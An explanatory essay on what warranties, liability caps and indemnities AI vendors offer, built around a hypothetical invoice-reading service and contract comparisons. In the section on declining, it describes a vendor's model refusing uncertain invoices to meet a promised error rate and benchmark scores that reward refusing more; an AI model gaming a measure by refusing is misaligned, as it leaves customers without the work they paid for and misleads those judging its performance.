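# Warranties and quality guarantees for software built on learned models

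## Software guarantees and what learned models change

A software guarantee is a vendor's promise to a customer about how a program will perform, with a consequence if it performs worse. Businesses have bought software on such promises for decades. The promises take a few standard forms, and most assume that the vendor and customer can look at what the program did and agree on whether it was wrong, though contracts rarely state this assumption.

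Products built on learned models strain that assumption. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. The best-known kind are the language models behind chatbots, and similar models now read documents and answer customers inside business software. A model's output is whatever it returns or does in response to an input. A vendor can rarely say in advance that every output will be right, and often cannot say what "right" would mean for every input, so it is not obvious what the vendor can promise or what a buyer should ask for.

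### From specification to service level

Assurance, meaning the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a claim about a system, conventionally has four steps. It starts with a specification, which states the required behaviour so that people can judge whether the product is right or wrong. The specification may be a long requirements document or a few pages of online help. A defect is a departure from the behaviour it states. Behaviour that the specification allows is not a defect, so a customer who dislikes it is objecting to the specification itself.

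The product then goes through an acceptance test, which both sides have agreed on and which it must pass before the customer has to accept or pay for it. Testers run the product on a set of inputs and list where the results depart from the specification. Because tests miss some defects, the vendor also gives a warranty. It promises that the product has no defects or, more modestly, that the vendor will repair those the customer reports within a certain period. Once the product is in daily use, a service level agreement (SLA) commits the vendor to a measured level of service and states the remedy for missing it. For example, a commitment to 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If downtime exceeds that, the customer typically gets a service credit, which is a discount on the fee.

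Most software guarantees don't work without a specification, because testers have nothing to compare results with and a customer's bug report is only an opinion. Availability guarantees still work, because a customer can check whether a server responds without judging what the response contains.

### The contract terms, applied to one service

Suppose a vendor sells a service that reads suppliers' invoices. Each month, a customer sends it 50,000 invoices and pays $20,000. The vendor promises that the service will misread at most 2% of the invoices. Each misreading that nobody corrects costs the customer $40.

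The 2% promise is an express warranty, a promise about quality that the seller makes in the contract or elsewhere. The law adds an implied warranty to a sale unless the seller validly excludes it. In the United States, the main source of warranty law is Article Two of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on sales that nearly every state has adopted. *Article Two Warranties in Commercial Transactions* (Goetz, Moore and colleagues, 1987) surveys how courts had applied it. Goods must be fit for their ordinary purposes, and also for the buyer's particular purpose if the seller knew of it and the buyer relied on the seller's judgment. Article Two covers goods but not services, so courts ask which part of a mixed deal predominates. In 1979 a federal appeals court treated a package of computer hardware and software as goods.

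A disclaimer excludes warranties, often by supplying the product "as is". A liability cap leaves the promises in force but limits the damages that one party can recover from the other, often to twelve months' fees, which here would be $240,000. Under an indemnity, the vendor covers the customer's losses from claims by outsiders, such as a patent holder who sues the customer for using the software. It does not cover the loss when a customer pays a supplier the wrong amount because the service misread a total.

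In the example, the vendor can keep its promise while its software misreads 2 per cent of 50,000 invoices, or 1,000 a month. If nobody catches any of these errors, they cost the customer $40,000, twice the fee.

### A tax calculator beside an invoice reader

For contrast, *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes a deliberately mundane conventional program that computes taxes. Its three parts calculate adjusted gross income, calculate deductions, and print the return. A finished return is either correct or wrong. Nobody would accept a tax calculator that was right for only 98% of users, because a wrong result for even one valid input is a bug. The programmer can also trace the bug to a particular part. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault is in the income part. Fixing that part never makes the whole program less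 correct, though it may expose an existing bug that the first one was hiding.

Their contrasting example is a system of three learned models that writes captions for photographs. It captioned one picture "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The object detector had reported a blender where there was none, though with low confidence. The language model then produced an odd sentence from the detected words, and the ranking model selected that sentence out of 500. It is not clear which part the developers should fix. When researchers corrected the detector's list of objects by hand for another photograph, of a teddy bear, the caption got worse because it now mentioned a person who was not there.

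The invoice reader is like the captions in this respect, even though its task is far better defined. Suppose it reads $1,840 where a smudged scan shows $1,340. The code contains no rule to read 3 as 8. The vendor can retrain the model on more smudged scans, but that may fix this error and introduce others. Under a promise of at most 2% errors, the misreading isn't a breach anyway, because it is one of the thousand errors the parties expected.

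Tax returns can be prepared by software built on written rules or on learned models. For *TaxLab*, a benchmark of AI tax filing, researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab wrote 3,142 executable rules of US income tax. Each rule ties one field of a form to an official source, and a certified accountant checked every one. Running the rules produces a completed return together with the path from the taxpayer's facts to each figure. The researchers then gave 55 invented taxpayers to AI agents built on nine models and scored the agents against those returns. On the strictest measure, the best agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, got every checked field right in 64.0% of filings. The agent running Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct final results, 81.8%. The agents had a harder task than the rules, since they had to notice missing facts and ask a simulated taxpayer for them within 30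 minutes. But their errors are also harder to trace. A reviewer can identify the provision behind any figure the rules produce, whereas the scores show only that Opus 5.5, for example, erred on the medical and dental deduction at 5.2 times its own average rate. That helps a reviewer decide where to look but not what to repair.

### Four properties that people run together

People who doubt that anyone can guarantee an AI product tend to give one of four reasons, often without distinguishing them: learned models have no complete specification, their errors are measured as rates, they may give different answers to the same request, and their behaviour may change when the vendor updates the model.

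Software can vary its output or change over time and still have a clear standard for judging it. A card-shuffling program returns a different order on every run but has a good specification. The vendor of hosted tax software changes its program every year, but the tax code remains the standard for judging the new version. If a customer installs a learned model on its own machines, freezes it and removes every source of chance, the program still misreads some invoices, by a procedure that nobody can write down.

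The missing specification is the most fundamental of the four. Kästner and colleagues point out that developers use machine learning precisely because they have no specification to program from. When a model reads invoices, a clerk can easily check a single output, because nearly every invoice has a correct total. But nobody has a rule for getting from the image to the total that works for every layout and smudge. With captions, even a single output is hard to judge, because people disagree about which caption is good.

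A vendor can promise that a certain percentage of a model's outputs will be correct, rather than that every output will be. Kästner and colleagues note that for some hard problems everyone would be happy with 30% accuracy, while for others 99% is only acceptable. If the vendor promises a rate, one wrong output does not prove a breach. The customer has to count errors over a defined set of invoices, which costs money and leaves some doubt about the true rate.

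Model updates invalidate a customer's earlier measurements. If a customer measured a rate of 1.5% in March, the vendor may have replaced the model by June, perhaps without notice. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary, lists such changes among the reasons why even the most deterministic settings do not keep a deployed product's behavior constant.

The last of the four, variation between identical requests, matters least for a guarantee. It is also the easiest to notice, since anyone can see it by asking a chatbot the same question twice.

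### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero the software takes the token with the highest score, so the same request should produce the same text, though on ordinary commercial services it often does not.

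*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) credits the now standard explanation to a September 2025 blog post by Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company. Engineers had tended to blame rounding errors together with the unpredictable timing of parallel computation on graphics chips. Rounding does play a part, because it can make a sum depend on the order of addition. On a machine that keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001.

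Thinking Machines argued that the order of additions changes with batch size, not timing. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the low-level routines that do the arithmetic ("kernels") group their additions according to the size of the batch. Other customers' traffic therefore changes the last digits of the token scores. This usually doesn't affect the output, but when two tokens nearly tie, the change can reverse their ranking, and every later token is then based on different text.

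*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) reports that a company sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct completions. They were all identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the 103rd. When the company used kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

Operators can make a model's answers repeatable, and doing so slows the model less than it used to, but no comparable setting turns off its errors. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, tested the repeatable mode of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. Eleven requests processed together produced 931 tokens a second, but when one of them needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch slowed to about 415. They suspected that this slowdown was why operators mostly reserved such modes for debugging and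 verification. By November 2026, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, had reduced the slowdown to between 4% and 17% more time per token.

Xin and colleagues also tested how much the variation matters. They gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to two openly available models, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, at three levels of server load. Under standard settings, the change in load altered the text of the response on 790 problems for the Qwen model and 484 for the Llama model, but it altered the final answer on only 33 and 16. Overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% for the Qwen model and between 94.6% and 94.9% for the Llama model. A vendor using either model would have kept a promise of 93% accuracy at all three loads and broken a promise of 96% at all three.

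On the same problems, SGLang's repeatable mode gave word-for-word identical output on every run. It scored 93.6% with one model and 94.7% with the other, so the same 84 and 70 answers, respectively, were marked wrong each time. Some were marked wrong because of faults in the answer key, and on a corrected set of problems all the modes scored around 96 or 97%. The rest were the models' own mistakes. A perfectly repeatable model can still be wrong, and a customer whose invoices it misreads gains little from knowing that it would misread them the same way again.

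Short answers to clear questions also vary less to begin with. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the fluctuation in token probabilities for four models on several kinds of chip and found it much the same for all of them. It was appreciable where the model gave a token a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. If that carries over to invoices, a model should read a clearly printed total the same way on every run, and its readings should vary mostly on smudged totals, where it was likely to make errors anyway.

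*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), however, argues that the effect of such variation is "not purely cosmetic", and for some products that must be right. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent in which a few different tokens turn an order lookup into an escalation to a human. Variation can also make a test less representative. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), running a prompt in a batch of 50 instead of alone changed the model's top-choice token on 1.0% of prompts, so a buyer who tests one invoice at a time is testing something slightly different from the service when it is busy. That 1.0% is not directly comparable with a promised error rate of 2%, because a changed token need not be a misread invoice, and some changes correct a wrong reading. A customer who can't reproduce an error may also struggle to prove that it happened, and Mahale warns that a replay is valid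 only on the same chips and software versions. Keeping the original outputs is a simpler remedy than making the model repeatable.

### How far conventional software really differs

Ordinary software is often uncertain too, and vendors sold a lot of it "as is". Kästner and colleagues note that programmers almost never see the strong formal specifications found in textbooks. Most specifications are informal or cover only part of the behaviour, and some exist only in people's heads. Parts that work alone can also fail when combined. In their example, one blog plugin replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and another turns ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it replaces the end of the weather tag. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of plugins, so nobody tests them all.

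*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) attempts to count where learned models affect established measures of software quality. It checks 366 measures from an existing standard against four characteristics of learned models and identifies only 20 of the 1,464 combinations as affected. This is a reason for buyers to keep the old checklist, though the count gives every measure equal weight. Most of the problems came from a lack of robustness and the lack of a requirements specification, which acceptance tests and warranties depend on.

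On specifications, the contrast is partly one of degree, but Kästner and colleagues point out that the makers of conventional software can, in principle, supply a missing specification on demand. When a tax calculator does something nobody foresaw, the parties can go back to the statute, write the missing rule and check the program against it, and the rule then covers every taxpayer. The parties to the invoice contract can agree that a particular total was $1,340, but that settles only one invoice out of 50,000 and leaves the next smudged scan as uncertain as before.

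## What conventional software contracts and AI contracts promise

Vendors disclaimed the quality of their software long before they sold language models, so a disclaimer in an AI contract does not show that guarantees have got worse. Finding out whether they have requires comparing AI contracts with the guarantees buyers of conventional software got, which depended on how they bought it. Someone who downloaded a program at home had to accept the seller's standard licence. A company buying an accounting system could sometimes negotiate and was more likely to get a promise about quality.

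### Consumer licences

*Warranties and Disclaimers in the Electronic Age* (Robert Hillman and Ibrahim Barakat, 2009) compares the promises software sellers made on their websites with the disclaimers in their licences. Of 54 consumer licences, 53 disclaimed the website's promises. A seller could advertise that a program recovers any deleted photograph and then disclaim that promise in the licence, though courts do not always allow this.

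Florencia Marotta-Wurgler's *What's in a Standard Form Contract?* (2007) compared 647 software licences with the rules that sales law supplies when a contract doesn't address an issue. Those rules are a demanding baseline because they include implied warranties. Almost all the licences favoured the seller overall. She and Robert Taylor later tracked 264 consumer licences from 2003 to 2010, years before chatbots, and found that sellers kept revising them.

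Online terms are one-sided whether or not the product uses a learned model. ConductAtlas' *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements* (2026), an entry in a database that tracks such terms, counts similar disclaimers on 292 of 352 platforms. Netflix, for example, promises nothing about picture quality. The category is loose, since one of the matching clauses only releases Apple from responsibility for another company's app. Even so, a consumer who uses a chatbot "as is" is in much the same position as one who uses a film-streaming or newsletter service.

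Following one company's terms over time gives a cleaner test, and in one case a promise disappeared. According to ConductAtlas' *Google Terms of Service* (2026), Google promised its users "reasonable skill and care" until April 19, 2026, when it began offering its services "as is" unless the terms for a particular service provide otherwise. The change covers Google's consumer services in general, so it doesn't look like a retreat over AI in particular. Users also lost less than it may seem, because a promise of skill and care concerns how the company works. A user who got a wrong answer would have had to show that Google was careless, and a careful company can still produce wrong answers.

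### The documentation warranty

The standard quality warranty in business software contracts is the documentation warranty, in which the vendor promises that the product will materially conform to its published documentation. The parties don't have to write a separate specification for the contract because the user manual serves as one. The word "materially" rules out claims over minor discrepancies, such as a mislabelled button.

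Google has made this promise for conventional software. Google Cloud (2020) warranted its paid "Premium Software" for one year from delivery, if the customer reported a fault within 30 days of discovering it. In terms for US government buyers, Google promises for 60 days that its software and services will perform substantially as the accompanying written materials describe. Short periods like these suit a program that does not change after delivery, because its defects are present from the first day and a diligent customer can look for them.

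The warranty is only as useful as the documentation. If the manual for a tax calculator states that the program works out deductions under current law, a wrong deduction departs from the manual and the customer has a claim. Suppose the help pages for the invoice reader state that it "extracts the total from each invoice", and it returns $1,840 where the invoice shows $1,340. The customer will argue that $1,840 is not the total, and the vendor will answer that a service which gets 98% of totals right conforms in all material respects. Both positions are reasonable, and without a stated error rate, the help pages give an arbitrator no way to choose between them.

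### The TermScout comparison

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of contract comes from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts for fairness. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares TermScout's figures for AI vendors with those for software as a service (SaaS), which vendors run on their own servers and rent out.

| Term in the contract | AI vendors | SaaS vendors |
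|---|---|---|
| Vendor warrants conformity with documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Vendor commits to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Contract caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Contract caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Vendor claims more rights over customer data than the service needs | 92% | 63% |
| Vendor indemnifies the customer against intellectual property claims | 33% | not given |

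AI vendors gave the documentation warranty less than half as often as SaaS vendors, but most SaaS vendors did not give it either. A buyer who moves from an ordinary SaaS contract to an AI contract therefore often has no such warranty to lose. Liability caps barely differ between the two kinds of contract.

Mack describes the AI contracts only as "a sampling" and does not say how many there were. If the percentages all describe the same group of contracts, that group must have included at least 24 for all of them to be possible after rounding. In a group of 24, 17% would be four contracts.

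Even then, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If 42% of all AI contracts contained a documentation warranty, a random sample of 24 would include four or fewer of them less than one time in a hundred. But the sample may not have been random, which is a more serious problem, and Mack does not explain how TermScout chose the contracts. If the AI group held more young companies with terms that customers accept by clicking, and the SaaS group held more established suppliers to large businesses, the gap may reflect the companies' age and size more than their use of learned models. The figures also count each contract once, however many customers it binds, so the terms of the largest vendors need to be read separately.

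### OpenAI's business agreement

OpenAI's public agreement for businesses took effect on January 1, 2026, and was still in place when ConductAtlas last captured it on October 21 (ConductAtlas, 2026). OpenAI's version for US government agencies, approved on April 30, 2026, contains the same warranty, word for word, as OpenAI's public text from May 2025.

OpenAI's warranty is a single sentence promising that its services "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation" throughout the contract. This lasts longer than Google's 60-day warranty, and longer than Google's one-year warranty if the customer stays with OpenAI for more than a year. On paper, an OpenAI customer has a better documentation warranty than some buyers of conventional software.

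How much the warranty covers depends on how the contract defines documentation. OpenAI defines it as whatever documentation it gives the customer "or otherwise makes publicly available". A developer guide plainly counts, but it is less clear whether a published test score does. A customer could argue that OpenAI made the score publicly available, and OpenAI could reply that a score reports a past test and does not describe how the service will behave.

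Under the disclaimer, OpenAI supplies the services "as is", subject to the warranty. It does not guarantee that they will meet the customer's requirements, that it will correct defects, or that "Customer Content" will be accurate. The contract defines Customer Content as both inputs and outputs, so the disclaimer covers the accuracy of what the models write. A separate clause makes the customer solely responsible for judging whether outputs are accurate and appropriate for its purpose.

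AI contracts therefore cover whether the service works as documented, but not whether its answers are correct. If the service keeps rejecting images under the documented size limit, the customer has a claim. The customer has no claim if the service accepts an image but misreads $1,340 as $1,840.

A buyer would be taking a risk by treating an accuracy figure in the documentation as a guarantee. The words "subject to" the warranty introduce the sentence that supplies the services "as is", but they don't appear in the later sentence that refuses to guarantee accuracy. So OpenAI could argue that the refusal applies whatever the documentation contains.

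An accuracy promise is safer in the order form, the short document that lists what the customer is buying and at what price, because the order form prevails if it conflicts with the rest of the agreement. OpenAI also includes a clause under which the written agreement replaces all earlier communications, spoken or written, and any terms printed on the customer's own purchase order are void. A figure of 98% accuracy that a salesperson mentions in a demonstration is therefore not part of the contract, but it would be if the order form included it. Hillman and Barakat found a similar problem in consumer licences, where sellers made promises on their websites and disclaimed them in the licence.

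OpenAI's earlier *Business Terms*, which seem to date from November 2023, already contained the documentation warranty, the refusal to guarantee accuracy and the cap at twelve months' payments. OpenAI's models improved enormously between then and 2026, but its promise about them became hardly any weaker or stronger.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, 2026, add conditions for particular products and override the main agreement where the two conflict. OpenAI offers test versions of its products without any warranty or indemnity. Users of ChatGPT for Healthcare must always verify its information and must not rely primarily or solely on its output when making decisions about a patient. Users of the financial products accept that data and output may be inaccurate, delayed or outdated. Customers who let an agent act for them are responsible for what it does, including what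 it buys.

### Anthropic's commercial terms

Under the heading "Warranties" in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as in force in November 2026, Anthropic warrants only that it has authority to enter the agreement and that doing so breaks none of its own corporate rules. The customer warrants the same, and also that it has the rights to whatever it submits. There is no documentation warranty. Anthropic supplies services and outputs "as is" and "as available", and expressly disclaims any warranty that they are accurate, complete or free of errors.

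The customer must also judge whether outputs suit its purpose, including where a person should review them, and tell its own users not to rely on factual statements in the outputs without checking them independently. If the invoice vendor builds its service on Anthropic's model, it must warn its customers that any total may be wrong while promising that at most 2% will be. The warning and the promise can both be true, but a customer that checks every total by hand has little use for the service.

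In practice the two companies differ less than their warranties suggest. Neither promises to pay for a misread total. An OpenAI customer has a claim if a documented feature fails to work. An Anthropic customer does not, but can end the contract at any time without proving that anything went wrong. For a customer that pays as it goes, being free to leave may be worth more than a warranty it would have to enforce in arbitration. OpenAI's public terms of May 2025 hold customers to any minimum spending they have committed to, with few exceptions, so the warranty matters more to customers with such commitments.

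### Google and IPsoft

Google's terms for generative AI are similar. Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity* reproduces a clause for Google's office software. In it, Google describes the AI features as "emerging technology" that may produce inaccurate or offensive output, and states that the output is not designed to meet the customer's regulatory, legal or other obligations. This exclusion would be awkward for software that reads invoices, since businesses read invoices partly to keep legally required accounts. Google does indemnify customers over a published list of services. The April 22, 2026 version of the list (Google Cloud, 2026) includes its Gemini language models and its image and video models, but only the generally available versions. In the terms Synthedia quoted, products still in testing came "as is" and with no indemnity.

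IPsoft, a vendor of business automation software, promises less than the other three. It says outputs are not "tested, verified, endorsed or guaranteed to be accurate" and leaves customers to review all of them. It also excludes claims that an output infringes somebody's intellectual property, so customers bear that risk as well as the risk that an output is wrong.

### What a customer could recover

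A vendor that promises accuracy can still limit its liability for breaking that promise. OpenAI caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event that gave rise to the liability, and Anthropic caps it at the fees for the previous twelve months. OpenAI lifts its cap for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities, and Anthropic lifts its cap only for indemnities.

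Suppose the invoice vendor copies such a cap into its own contract, promises an error rate of at most 2%, and misreads 5%. That is 2,500 errors a month, 1,500 more than the contract allows. At $40 each, the extra errors cost the customer $60,000 a month, or $240,000 after four months. A customer of several years has paid $240,000 over the past year, so the cap would just cover the loss. A customer that signed up four months ago has paid only $80,000 and can recover no more than that. The cap is lowest in the first months, when a new service is also most likely to fall short.

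OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude indirect and consequential damages, and this exclusion may matter more than the cap. In a sale, the direct loss is usually the difference in value between the product as promised and the product as delivered. Consequential losses result from using the product. Money that a customer overpays to a supplier because of a misread total looks consequential. If an arbitrator agrees, the customer gets back part of its fee but nothing for the $40 per error. A buyer who negotiates only for a higher cap could therefore still recover almost nothing.

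These terms also limit what the invoice vendor can recover from its own supplier. If it pays $3,000 a month for the underlying language model, it could recover at most $36,000 from the model company, while it might owe one customer $240,000. It would probably recover nothing, because the model company never promised accuracy. A vendor that promises an error rate for software built on another company's model bears almost all the risk, so it has a strong reason to copy its supplier's disclaimer.

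### Copyright claims and wrong answers

OpenAI and Anthropic take no responsibility for the accuracy of an output, but they do protect customers against intellectual property claims. If an outsider sues a customer claiming that an output infringes intellectual property, OpenAI will indemnify the customer, and Anthropic will defend the case and pay the judgment or an approved settlement. The liability cap does not apply to these promises. Google Cloud describes two separate indemnities, one for its use of training data and one for generated output.

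Differences between the two risks help explain this. The vendor chose the training data and the customer cannot inspect it, so the vendor is the natural party to answer for it. Copyright claims are also manageable for a vendor because an outsider has to file each one and a court or arbitrator decides it. Wrong answers are far more numerous, and no court decides which ones are wrong. At the promised rate of 2%, one invoice customer would have 12,000 misread invoices a year, and somebody would have to work out the correct total for each.

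The vendor also has its own reasons to defend these cases. If a court ruled in a suit against one customer that training on certain books was unlawful, the ruling would threaten the vendor's business with every other customer. The indemnity lets the vendor choose the lawyers and direct the defence, which it would probably want to do even if customers didn't ask.

Customers do ask about copyright suits, however, because the potential cost is hard for them to estimate. A business can estimate the cost of misread totals by checking a few hundred invoices, and can reduce it by hiring a clerk. It has no comparable way to estimate what a publisher might demand. A vendor that covers this risk makes its product much easier to buy, and doing so may cost the vendor little if there are few suits.

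The exclusions keep that cost down. OpenAI does not cover a customer that knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, ignored the filtering or citation features, modified the output, or used it in combination with other companies' products. Anthropic has a similar exclusion for combinations and also excludes patented inventions that appear in an output. The exclusion for combinations matters to software developers because an application almost always combines a model's output with something else. Anthropic's applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination, so the parties could dispute how much of a claim is excluded.

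The indemnity gives real protection to an advertising agency that publishes generated pictures, but almost none to the invoice customer, because nobody is likely to claim copyright in the fact that a supplier charged $1,340. Only a third of AI vendors in the TermScout data offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, so the practice of the largest companies is a poor guide to what other vendors offer.

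### The vendors' case for disclaiming accuracy

Model companies have a good argument for refusing to guarantee outputs, since they control neither the inputs nor how customers use the results. One customer may send a sharp scan and another a photograph of a crumpled receipt. The same model, at the same price, may read an invoice for one business and write a birthday poem for another. A wrong word in the poem costs nothing, but a wrong digit in a large payment could cost more than the customer spends on the model in a year. If a company guaranteed accuracy at a single price, customers with low-risk uses would subsidize those with high-risk ones.

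Mack reports that vendors also argue that rigid warranties are hard to enforce because AI is probabilistic. This argument is weaker, because a vendor can still promise a rate, and insurers routinely cover events they can predict only as rates. Mack suggests tying warranties to performance measures, with retraining or service credits as the remedy, and perhaps having insurers back the warranties.

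The argument about control is also weaker for more specialised products. The vendor of the invoice reader chose the task and knows what an invoice looks like, so it can limit its promise to printed invoices above a certain resolution and exclude the crumpled receipts. OpenAI and Anthropic already exclude claims that arise from the customer's own inputs or changes from their indemnities. Similar exclusions would work for promises about accuracy.

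Lack of control is not the whole explanation, because OpenAI's terms don't promise more when the company knows more about how its product will be used. With ChatGPT for Healthcare and its financial products, OpenAI knows its users' profession and roughly what they will ask, yet it adds specific warnings and no performance warranty. The higher stakes in those fields may well explain the caution, but in that case the obstacle is the size of the possible loss rather than ignorance of how customers will use the product.

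Vendors of specialised products have two better objections to guaranteeing an error rate. One is that the guarantee attracts customers whose data produces the most errors. A business with thousands of faded, handwritten invoices gains the most from a guaranteed error rate of 2% or less, so it will be the keenest to sign. A vendor that based its price on clean scans would lose money on such customers. It can protect itself by testing a sample of each customer's invoices before quoting a rate, but this adds some expense.

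A guarantee can also make customers careless. If the vendor pays $40 for each uncorrected error above the limit, the customer has less reason to pay a clerk to catch errors, even where the clerk would cost less than the errors do. The vendor could instead pay only part of the loss, as an insurer does when it makes policyholders pay the first few hundred dollars of a claim. Such problems are ordinary in pricing and drafting contracts, and they make an accuracy warranty more expensive but not impossible.

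### Why disclaimers persist

*Learning in Standard Form Contracts*, by Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, gives a reason why competing vendors might not offer accuracy warranties even if some would pay for themselves. A seller drafting a contract does not know in advance what each term will cost. It learns the cost of a warranty over time by offering one and receiving claims. If it disclaims instead, customers absorb the losses, no claims arrive, and the seller never learns what the warranty would have cost.

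As a result, a seller whose warranty was too generous learns this from the claims and withdraws it, while a seller that was too cautious gets no such signal and keeps disclaiming. Over time, an industry can end up with disclaimers almost everywhere, including in markets where customers would have paid more for the warranty than it cost to provide.

In a hypothetical example, the invoice vendor is considering whether to pay one customer $40 for every misreading above 2%. It thinks there is a two-in-three chance that its true error rate is 1.5%, in which case the promise costs nothing, and a one-in-three chance that the rate is 5%, in which case the promise costs $60,000 a month. The expected cost is therefore $20,000 a month, but the customer would pay only an extra $5,000 a month for the promise. A vendor that compares these two figures will disclaim, and it will do so again next month because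 the figures will be the same.

Suppose instead that the vendor tries the promise for one month, with a right to withdraw it afterwards. The trial loses $15,000 on average, but the vendor learns the true error rate. If the rate is 5%, the vendor withdraws the promise. If it is 1.5%, the vendor keeps the promise and earns $5,000 each month afterwards. Over three years, the average gain from those later months is two thirds of 35 times $5,000, or about $117,000. After subtracting the $15,000, the trial is worth about $102,000, which makes it a better choice than the disclaimer over three years, even though the disclaimer is better for any single month considered alone.

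The model fits AI vendors imperfectly. The invoice vendor can learn its error rate without selling a warranty, by paying people to check a sample of its outputs. But this wouldn't show how many customers would claim under a warranty, how much they would say each error cost, or whether they would stop checking the outputs. A company that sells a general-purpose model knows even less, because it doesn't know what most wrong outputs cost the people who receive them.

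To find out what performance warranties would cost, vendors also have cheaper options than changing their standard terms. They can promise a level of accuracy in a few customers' order forms, or let an insurer collect the claims and set a price. Until more vendors do this, the small share of AI contracts with any performance warranty is weak evidence that such warranties would cost too much, because most vendors that refuse to offer one have never had a claim from which to estimate the cost.

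## Specifying what a model should do

Before a vendor can put an accuracy promise in an order form, the vendor and the customer have to agree on what counts as a correct answer. They can do this even for a task nobody can write rules for, such as reading a smudged total, because a specification only has to let people recognise a correct answer.

Seed merchants sell on the same basis. They can't tell which seeds in a packet will sprout, but they can state on the label what percentage germinate under standard conditions.

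The approach works less well when right answers are harder to recognise. Two clerks will almost always agree on a total, less often on which budget an expense belongs to, and perhaps rarely on whether a summary of a contract is fair. A vendor of contract summaries can still specify the parts that people can check, such as whether the summary lists every payment date.

### A specification for the invoice reader

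The terms below define the 2% promise precisely enough that two people could apply it separately and get nearly the same count. The thresholds are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Part | Term |
|---|---|
| Task | Return each invoice's total: what the supplier charges on that invoice, with tax and after discounts, leaving out balances from earlier invoices |
| Population | All printed invoices in US dollars that the customer submits in a calendar month, scanned at 200 dots per inch or better |
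| Error | The returned total differs from the correct one by a cent or more; differences of format do not count |
| Severity | An error is serious if the total is wrong by more than $100, or if the service returns any total for an illegible scan; other errors are minor |
| Declining | The service may pass an invoice to a clerk instead of returning a total, for at most 4% of legible invoices |
| Disputed cases | A clerk reads the image without seeing the service's answer. If the two differ, a second clerk does the same. If the clerks disagree, a person named in the contract decides, and may declare the scan illegible |
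| Permitted rates | Errors on at most 2% of invoices in the population, and serious errors on at most 0.2% |
| Conditions | The customer sends unedited files, keeps the vendor's settings and submits no more than 60,000 invoices a month |

The task has to be described in detail. Suppose an invoice charges $1,340, adds an unpaid balance of $500 from the month before, and prints "amount due: $1,840" at the bottom. If the terms call for only the new charges, a model that returns $1,840 is wrong even though it read every digit correctly, because the customer already has the earlier invoice and would pay the $500 twice. Another customer might want the total amount due, in which case $1,340 would be wrong.

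It matters which invoices a promised error rate covers, because the rate depends on the mix of invoices as well as on the model. Suppose the model misreads 1% of printed invoices and 12% of handwritten ones. If 5% of the customer's invoices are handwritten, the overall error rate is 1.55%. If a new group of small suppliers raises that share to 15%, the rate rises to 2.65%, and a vendor that promised 2% on all invoices has broken its promise without changing its product. Covering only printed invoices protects the vendor from this, but handwritten invoices would then account for 68% of the errors, so the promise would cover less than a third of them. Before signing, a customer should find out what share of its invoices the promise excludes, and may want a second, looser rate for those.

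The parties should also settle whether an invoice is covered before anyone knows whether the service read it correctly. Otherwise the vendor has a reason to find fault with the scan whenever the service makes an error. When the file arrives, software can record its resolution and a clerk can mark any handwriting.

Severity needs its own limit because the $40 cost of an uncorrected error is an average. If a minor error costs $20 and a serious one $220, then 900 minor and 100 serious errors cost the customer $40,000 a month. With 700 minor and 300 serious errors, the cost doubles to $80,000, although the error rate is still 2%. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), a method for testing whether language models follow a given rulebook, bases the severity of each rule on its wording, so that a strict obligation weighs more than three times as much as a soft one. An invoice customer knows roughly what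 its errors cost, so it can base severity on those costs instead, which is better than relying on wording.

### When the model may decline

A vendor whose model may decline to answer can meet almost any error rate. Suppose the service would misread 2,500 of the 50,000 invoices, or 5%, if it had to answer every time. It declines the 4,000 it is least sure of, which contain 1,600 of the errors. That leaves 900 errors, or 1.8% of all invoices. If a clerk costs $2 an invoice, the customer spends $8,000 to avoid $64,000 in losses, and may even be pleased. But it bought the service to save clerks' time, and without the 4% cap on declined invoices, the vendor could decline half of them and still meet the error rate.

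Rhodes and Singer's scores had the same problem. They left out any question that a model declined, so a model could score better by refusing more. To check whether this mattered, the researchers counted each refusal as a violation. On one rulebook, this lowered three models' scores by 1.3 to 2.9 points but didn't change their order, so refusals had not produced the result.

For an illegible scan, declining is the only right answer. Those refusals therefore don't count towards the cap, and a guess counts as a serious error. A clerk knows to look at the scan if the result is blank, but has no reason to check a plausible figure such as $1,840.

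### Who decides, and by what wording

People who check the model make mistakes too. If the service misreads 1.5% of invoices and the checking clerk misreads 1%, the two will disagree on about 2.5%, and a vendor well within its promised error rate can appear to have exceeded it. To correct for this, a second clerk only has to reread the disagreements, about 25 in every thousand invoices checked. Both clerks must work without seeing the service's answer, or they will tend to agree with it.

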